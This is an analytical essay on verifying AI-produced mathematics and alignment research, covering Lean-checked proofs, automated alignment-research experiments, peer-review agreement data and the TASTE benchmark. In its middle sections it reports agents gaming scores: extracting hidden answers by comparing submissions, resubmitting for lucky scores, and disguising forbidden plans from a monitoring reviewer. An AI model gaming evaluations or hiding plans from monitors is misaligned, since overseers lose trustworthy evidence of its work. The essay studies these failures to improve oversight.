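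A certificate also used to take far more work to produce than the proof it certified. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and, by Anthropic's count, 29,500 intermediate theorems. People had already proved the theorem, so almost all the work went into making the proof checkable by machine. AI-written proofs are often much longer than they need to be, so line counts exaggerate the difference, but the time required still fell from decades of work to days.

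### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and it can be written in one line:

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \ne 1,\;\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained only a four-page note and the code, with no paper. The code is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At one line every ten seconds, reading it would take about 24 working years.

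Computers checked the proof in minutes. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks made on the first day. The exported proof is a 61.6-gigabyte file. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. An older version of con-leche did not support one construction in the proof, so it gave no verdict, as a sound but incomplete checker should. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the result the next day.

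When a referee checks a proof by hand, checking it and understanding it are mostly the same work. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof of the hypothesis for 167 years. Machines checked one in an afternoon, but Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct its ideas. A person can therefore be sure that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Interactive proofs can have the same effect, as when the verifier learns that two graphs differ but not how.

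Lean itself could be wrong. Bugs in its kernel, the small program that checks each step, have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. For the Riemann proof, several groups ran independently written checkers in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have been formally proved sound, in proofs that rest on set theory. All of them read an inert data file, so malicious code hidden in the Lean source could not interfere. A false proof would have had to get past every checker, which is much harder than getting past nine copies of one language model that make nearly the same mistakes.

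### What the certificate covers

Lean's certificate covers only the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement expresses what they meant. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four things the communities checked: the statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid. Machines did nearly all the work on the last three. For the first, experts had vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof.

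The four criteria come from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful.

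People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem weaker is more dangerous, because an AI system can then prove the weaker theorem and every machine check will pass. For example, a version for positive numbers that covered only exponents divisible by 4 would be true and fairly easy to prove, since Fermat proved it.

Reading the statement can also be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes the machine check. An incomplete list would make the theorem false,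 so this is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, but it is much weaker evidence that no definition is too broad.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, so the certificate is for a different theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

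### The proof people read and the proof Lean checked

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the formal proof, not the one written in English. They asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The chatbot returned valid Lean code that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean confirmed the theorem, which was true, without detecting the error in the written proof.

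This happens because the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

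They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with the other undecidability results, this concerns arbitrary texts. The theorem does not show that a particular paper can't be translated faithfully, because its author can write less ambiguously or mark which piece of code corresponds to each lemma.

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries mainly that someone may code the theorem itself wrongly, so that Lean verifies something other than what people intended. Gasarch cites Bastounis and colleagues in support, but the two concerns have different consequences. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs a correct formal statement and can ignore the English proof, while someone who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound or learn why the theorem is true also needs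 the English proof to be right.

Machine checking has two limits that matter for alignment. Suppose an AI system supplies a design, a machine-checked proof that the design is safe, and a readable explanation of the proof. People would have to check for themselves that the formal definition of "safe" was adequate, and the machine check would not cover the explanation.

How much work this checking leaves for people depends on whether the difficulty lies in the statement or the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is one line resting on a vetted library and the proof is 17.4 million lines, so handing the proof to a machine removes nearly all the work. In alignment, most of the difficulty may lie in the specification, which nobody knows how to write. Gasarch's mother asked whether AI could fix her answering machine and then have Lean verify that it works. Before Lean could do that,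 somebody would have to define formally what it means for an answering machine to work.

### Alignment research with a score

Some alignment tasks come close to meeting Wei's conditions because researchers have given them a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, using a weak model with about half a billion parameters to supervise a strong model with four billion. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, learning only from the weak model's unreliable labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 for a perfectly supervised strong model.

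Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only 112 hours, and the researchers were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. Even so, the difference in hours alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a large gap.

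The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak model's labels nor the strong model's judgement. An agent also extracted hidden answers by submitting its predictions twice, with the answer to one question changed, and comparing the scores.

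Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The team therefore reserved the mathematics and programming tasks to test whether methods carried over. The best method from the chat task worked on both, while a second method worked on mathematics but not on programming.

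The excellent score on small models has not yet led to a measurable gain on a production model. The team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

### Ten failures in small models

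In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues published a broader and more careful experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one failure at a time in models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

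For each failure, three to five benchmarks measured the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so they could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The team also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

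The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them entirely. The top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In audits where another AI system tried to provoke misconduct over several turns, the trained models did better in almost every case. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

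For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities, so the human ideas were very easy to beat there.

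The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points above average. The study therefore shows that agents can produce many good candidates for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, but not that they have better ideas than people who can run experiments.

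In a separate test, closer to real products, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit itself, so the result is less informative than a gain on a hidden benchmark.

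A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, and none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The true rate may be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases. The team acknowledges that its agents were not trying hard to evade the monitor.

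### Passing the check and solving the problem

Those 26 cases point to a difference between mathematical proofs and alignment scores as evidence. In mathematics, an AI system can try a thousand times until Lean accepts a proof, and that proof is as good as any other. Wei makes the same point about AlphaEvolve, which can fit its search to a single problem because only the solution to that problem matters. In alignment, the score is only a proxy for good behaviour, so repeated attempts raise the score but make it weaker evidence. Scored alignment tasks can meet Wei's first three conditions but fail the fourth.

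The experiments are good evidence that AI can already take over much of the work of proposing methods and testing them against a score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. This fits Wei's advice to prepare the check in advance, and researchers may be able to turn more of alignment into scored tasks. But they have no score for whether they are measuring the right thing. Anthropic writes that measuring success in alignment research in general is "enormously challenging".

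Leike said in April 2026 that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He and his colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason, since a good method would let people's weak supervision guide AI systems on tasks that have no score. The plan is sensible, but researchers can calculate PGR only where they have the correct answers. They would have to trust that a method developed on tasks with answers also worked on tasks without them. The second method's failure on programming shows that a method can fail to transfer even between tasks that have answers.

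Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too rare in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Yueh-Han's team worries that, as a result, alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Wei's law predicts the same imbalance. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore no reason to expect equally rapid progress on the unscored parts of alignment, and may leave those parts further behind.

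When a score doesn't improve, researchers at least know that they haven't succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about research that looks convincing but contains an error nobody notices, so that people become confident in a system that isn't aligned. This could happen even if the AI systems doing the research weren't trying to sabotage it. Researchers can learn little about how often it would happen from experiments with reliable scores, because the scores expose many of the errors that people would otherwise have to find.

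Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as Leike's argument predicts. But they expect verification to become harder if developers train agents only for results, since the agents may then produce methods that score well but that nobody can follow.

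## How well people and models judge research that no machine can check

Most alignment research has no score, so somebody has to judge it. Without a score, nobody can directly measure how often those judgements are right, but researchers can measure how often two judges agree. The largest experiments of this kind come from NeurIPS, the conference whose reviewers Leike cited as evidence that research is easier to check than to do.

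### Two committees, the same papers

As programme chairs in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports 203 disagreements. Leike's claim that committees agree 77 per cent of the time comes from this second experiment.

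Two committees that accept few papers will agree about most of them without reading any. If each accepts a share a of the papers at random, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

which is 62.5 per cent when a is 25 per cent. The last column of the table shows how far the committees got from chance towards perfect agreement.

| Experiment | Share accepted | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Gap closed |
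|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 31% |
| 2021 | 22.7% | 77.0% | 64.9% | 35% |
| 2021, without withdrawn papers | 26.2% | 73.4% | 61.3% | 31% |
| 2021, talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 8% |

The third row leaves out 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The 77 per cent figure includes them as agreements, although neither committee reached a decision on them. This is defensible, because both committees would probably have rejected most of them. But the 2014 figure leaves out papers that didn't complete the process, and when both figures leave them out, the two experiments have almost the same result.

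Leike also writes that committees agree 94 per cent of the time on accepting papers rated worthy of a talk or a "spotlight". But that figure measures agreement over all submissions, most of which neither committee rated that highly. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if the conference had accepted only those papers, the committees would have disagreed about 5.8 per cent of all submissions (their published counts give 5.4). Committees choosing at random would have agreed almost as often, because both would have turned down nearly every paper. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. An overlap of at least three would happen by chance about one time in 20. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee picked, the other committee rejected 26 outright.

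The 77 per cent is therefore some evidence of shared judgement, but the 94 per cent is almost none. Leike estimated that reviewing a paper takes about a hundredth of the effort of writing it. With that effort, the committees got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Leike called this agreement incredibly high, and higher than the 70 to 80 per cent among the people who rated answers for OpenAI. But if those raters were choosing between two answers, they would have agreed half the time by chance, so 75 per cent agreement would be halfway from chance to perfect, further than the committees got.

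The chairs asked senior committee members about the disagreements. In 48 per cent of responses, members said the paper was borderline and there was no real dispute. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee, and in only 7 per cent they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee wanted to accept had flaws that the chairs considered fatal, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Christiano expects people to be able to confirm most flaws once someone points them out, but those two cases show that people can know about a flaw and still disagree about how much it matters.

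### Agreeing and being right

Perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right either. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that always agree because they both accept papers according to how many references the papers contain. If every paper has a correct decision, exactly one committee is right when they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong when they agree. With 77 per cent agreement, their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 11.5 to 88.5 per cent.

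Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, there was a weak but real correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure attention rather than truth, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. That skill is useful for discarding bad alignment research, but less useful for deciding which proposal to rely on.

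More time may not fix this. In 2021 the chairs also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time, even though they had worked on them for far longer than any reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half the variation in reviewers' scores is individual opinion. They call the other half objective quality, but their statistical model only identifies what reviewers have in common, so it would also count a prejudice shared by all reviewers as quality.

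### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a similar measurement for alignment research. The test is to identify which of two proposals for safety experiments an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 questions. It had derived most of the questions by working backwards from real proposals for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

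Researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed with those of researchers in the other pair 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, when chance is 50. Agreement rose to 68 per cent only among judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept those judgements, required a difference of at least two points between the proposals, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

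They then estimated how well a person would do on the test by comparing its labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the labeller. The labels and scores agreed on 77 per cent of the 85 pairs without ties, and on 83 per cent of the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. These figures cover the clearest cases, because the filters removed most of the pairs that researchers found hard to separate. They also partly reflect how typical one researcher's views are, because that researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

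The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the worst scored 41. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from a model that guessed. Even if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it did more reasoning, and it got 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues had asked both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged same-question pairs that way anyway. Hiding the question improved the models' scores on those pairs by 17 points on average.

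The gap between people and models, 77 against 60 per cent, is also uncertain because four proposals each appear in ten pairs, so an unusual opinion about one of them can affect ten results. Without those four, 52 pairs remain. On these, the estimate for people falls to 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent, but 52 pairs are too few to establish a difference of that size.

Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56 per cent. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026 and among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored 51 and 48 per cent respectively. Given the margin of error, these scores don't show that models' judgement got worse, but they also show no sign of the rapid progress AI has made in mathematics.

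In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so this is a fair criticism of the 77 per cent as a measure of what experts can do. According to the transcripts, 23 per cent of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal or both researchers found it confusing. But another 44 per cent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and more reading time would not settle most of those.

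A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with ten researchers, but the model may still be right. A model that could predict the experiments' results would lose points wherever the researchers had guessed badly. Running the experiments in both proposals of a pair could test those guesses, but people would still have to judge which results mattered more for safety.

### Good questions and good designs

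Models do much better when experiments return a score. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose which experiments to run in that setting, and the best model beat the human experts. Poor results on TASTE therefore don't show that models have bad research judgement in general, and they may lack good judgement mainly when they get no feedback to correct them.

Two studies from November 2026 disagree about which part of AI systems' research judgement is weakest. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human research communities went on to publish, and found almost the reverse. The models were fairly good at finding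 the directions that people pursued, but had more trouble turning them into concrete approaches.

Both results can be true because the standards differ. Hall and Myers compared models with one outstanding scholar, whose questions are presumably better than most, while *IdeaTaste* rewards proposing what a whole community was about to do anyway. An original idea would score badly on that measure even if it was good. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also gave the lowest ratings to those unlike any human paper, which suggests that most of those proposals were not good ideas that people had missed.

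The same experts found that the gap between AI proposals and human papers was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. A reviewer who has learned from human work that clear writing usually goes with clear thinking may therefore trust AI proposals too much.

Citations could replace expert opinion as the standard. *TastyBench* tried this in 2025 by asking models which of two papers would gather citations faster, and the models did poorly. But the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research, and the results from NeurIPS also suggest this.

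### Writing, judging and criticising

In 2022, OpenAI compared how well models write answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and point out what is wrong with the bad ones. If a model judges better than it writes, checking is easier than finding for that model. If it judges better than it criticises, it can detect flaws that it doesn't report. Leike's team found the gap between judging and criticising to be surprisingly small.

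The team then looked for a clear example of such a gap in toy problems and programming tasks they had built for the purpose. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike reported that they had struggled to find one, and took this as a sign that models were quite good at telling people what was wrong with their work. But a small gap is reassuring only when the model judges well. A model that can't tell a sound proposal from a flawed one also has a gap of zero, because it has no hidden knowledge to report. Later experiments on debate fit this, since critics helped only when they recognised wrong answers better than the judge did.

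TASTE allows a rough comparison between writing and judging research proposals. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and researchers thought some were as good as an experienced colleague's, but it scored only 45 per cent when choosing between them. On this task it seems to have been no better at checking proposals than at writing good ones. The comparison is a little unfair because Opus 4.6 had already helped to discard the proposals it rated as weak, so the remaining differences in quality were more likely to be ones it couldn't detect.

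### What gets through an imperfect checker

A checker can be right most of the time and still be a poor filter. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 proposals are sound, and a checker accepts 77 per cent of the sound ones and 23 per cent of the unsound ones. These acceptance rates are illustrative. The 77 per cent figure matches TASTE's estimate of human agreement, but nobody has measured how often reviewers accept sound alignment proposals.

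The checker accepts 77 of the 100 sound proposals and 2,277 of the 9,900 unsound ones, so about 3 per cent of the proposals it accepts are sound. If it never accepted an unsound proposal, every proposal it accepted would be sound, even if it accepted only one of the 100 sound ones. A verifier for a problem in NP never accepts an invalid solution, so people can run it on any number of attempts and trust the first that passes.

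Several imperfect checkers can approach this if their mistakes are independent. Each check a proposal passes then multiplies the odds that it is sound by 77/23, or about 3.3. The table shows the results when a proposal has to pass every check. In the last two columns, the error rates at the first check are the same, but 4.6 per cent of the unsound proposals contain a mistake that no checker can see.

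| Checks passed | Sound proposals left | Unsound left, independent errors | Share sound | Unsound left, shared blind spot | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 2,277 | 3% | 2,277 | 3% |
| 2 | 59 | 524 | 10% | 807 | 7% |
| 3 | 46 | 120 | 27% | 523 | 8% |
| 4 | 35 | 28 | 56% | 468 | 7% |
| 6 | 21 | 1 | 93% | 456 | 4% |

With independent errors, six checks are enough to make the accepted proposals mostly sound, but they also reject 79 of the 100 good ones. With the blind spot, the share of accepted proposals that are sound never gets above 8 per cent. It falls after the third check, because further checks keep rejecting sound proposals while the 455 or so with the invisible mistake pass every time. If the checkers made exactly the same mistakes, as copies of one model nearly do, the share would stay at 3 per cent however many checkers there were.

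The checkers agree on every proposal that passes all six checks, so nobody could use their verdicts on those proposals to tell these cases apart. That would require another kind of evidence, such as an experiment or a review method that doesn't rely on the same assumptions.

Some automated checkers are far more lenient than the one in this example. *SoundnessBench* (2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and asked models whether the proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but rejected only 5.4 per cent of those they considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6 per cent, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If 1 per cent of proposals were sound, less than 2 per cent of those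 the model accepted would be sound with either prompt.

The result also depends on who writes the proposals. If half of them are sound, a checker that accepts 77 per cent of sound proposals and 23 per cent of unsound ones will produce an accepted set that is 77 per cent sound. Peer review can be useful despite so much disagreement partly because most scientists have tried to get things right before a reviewer sees their work. An AI system that easily produces thousands of proposals may start with a much smaller share of sound ones, and training it on reviewers' verdicts could raise the share of unsound proposals accepted by favouring persuasive work over correct work.
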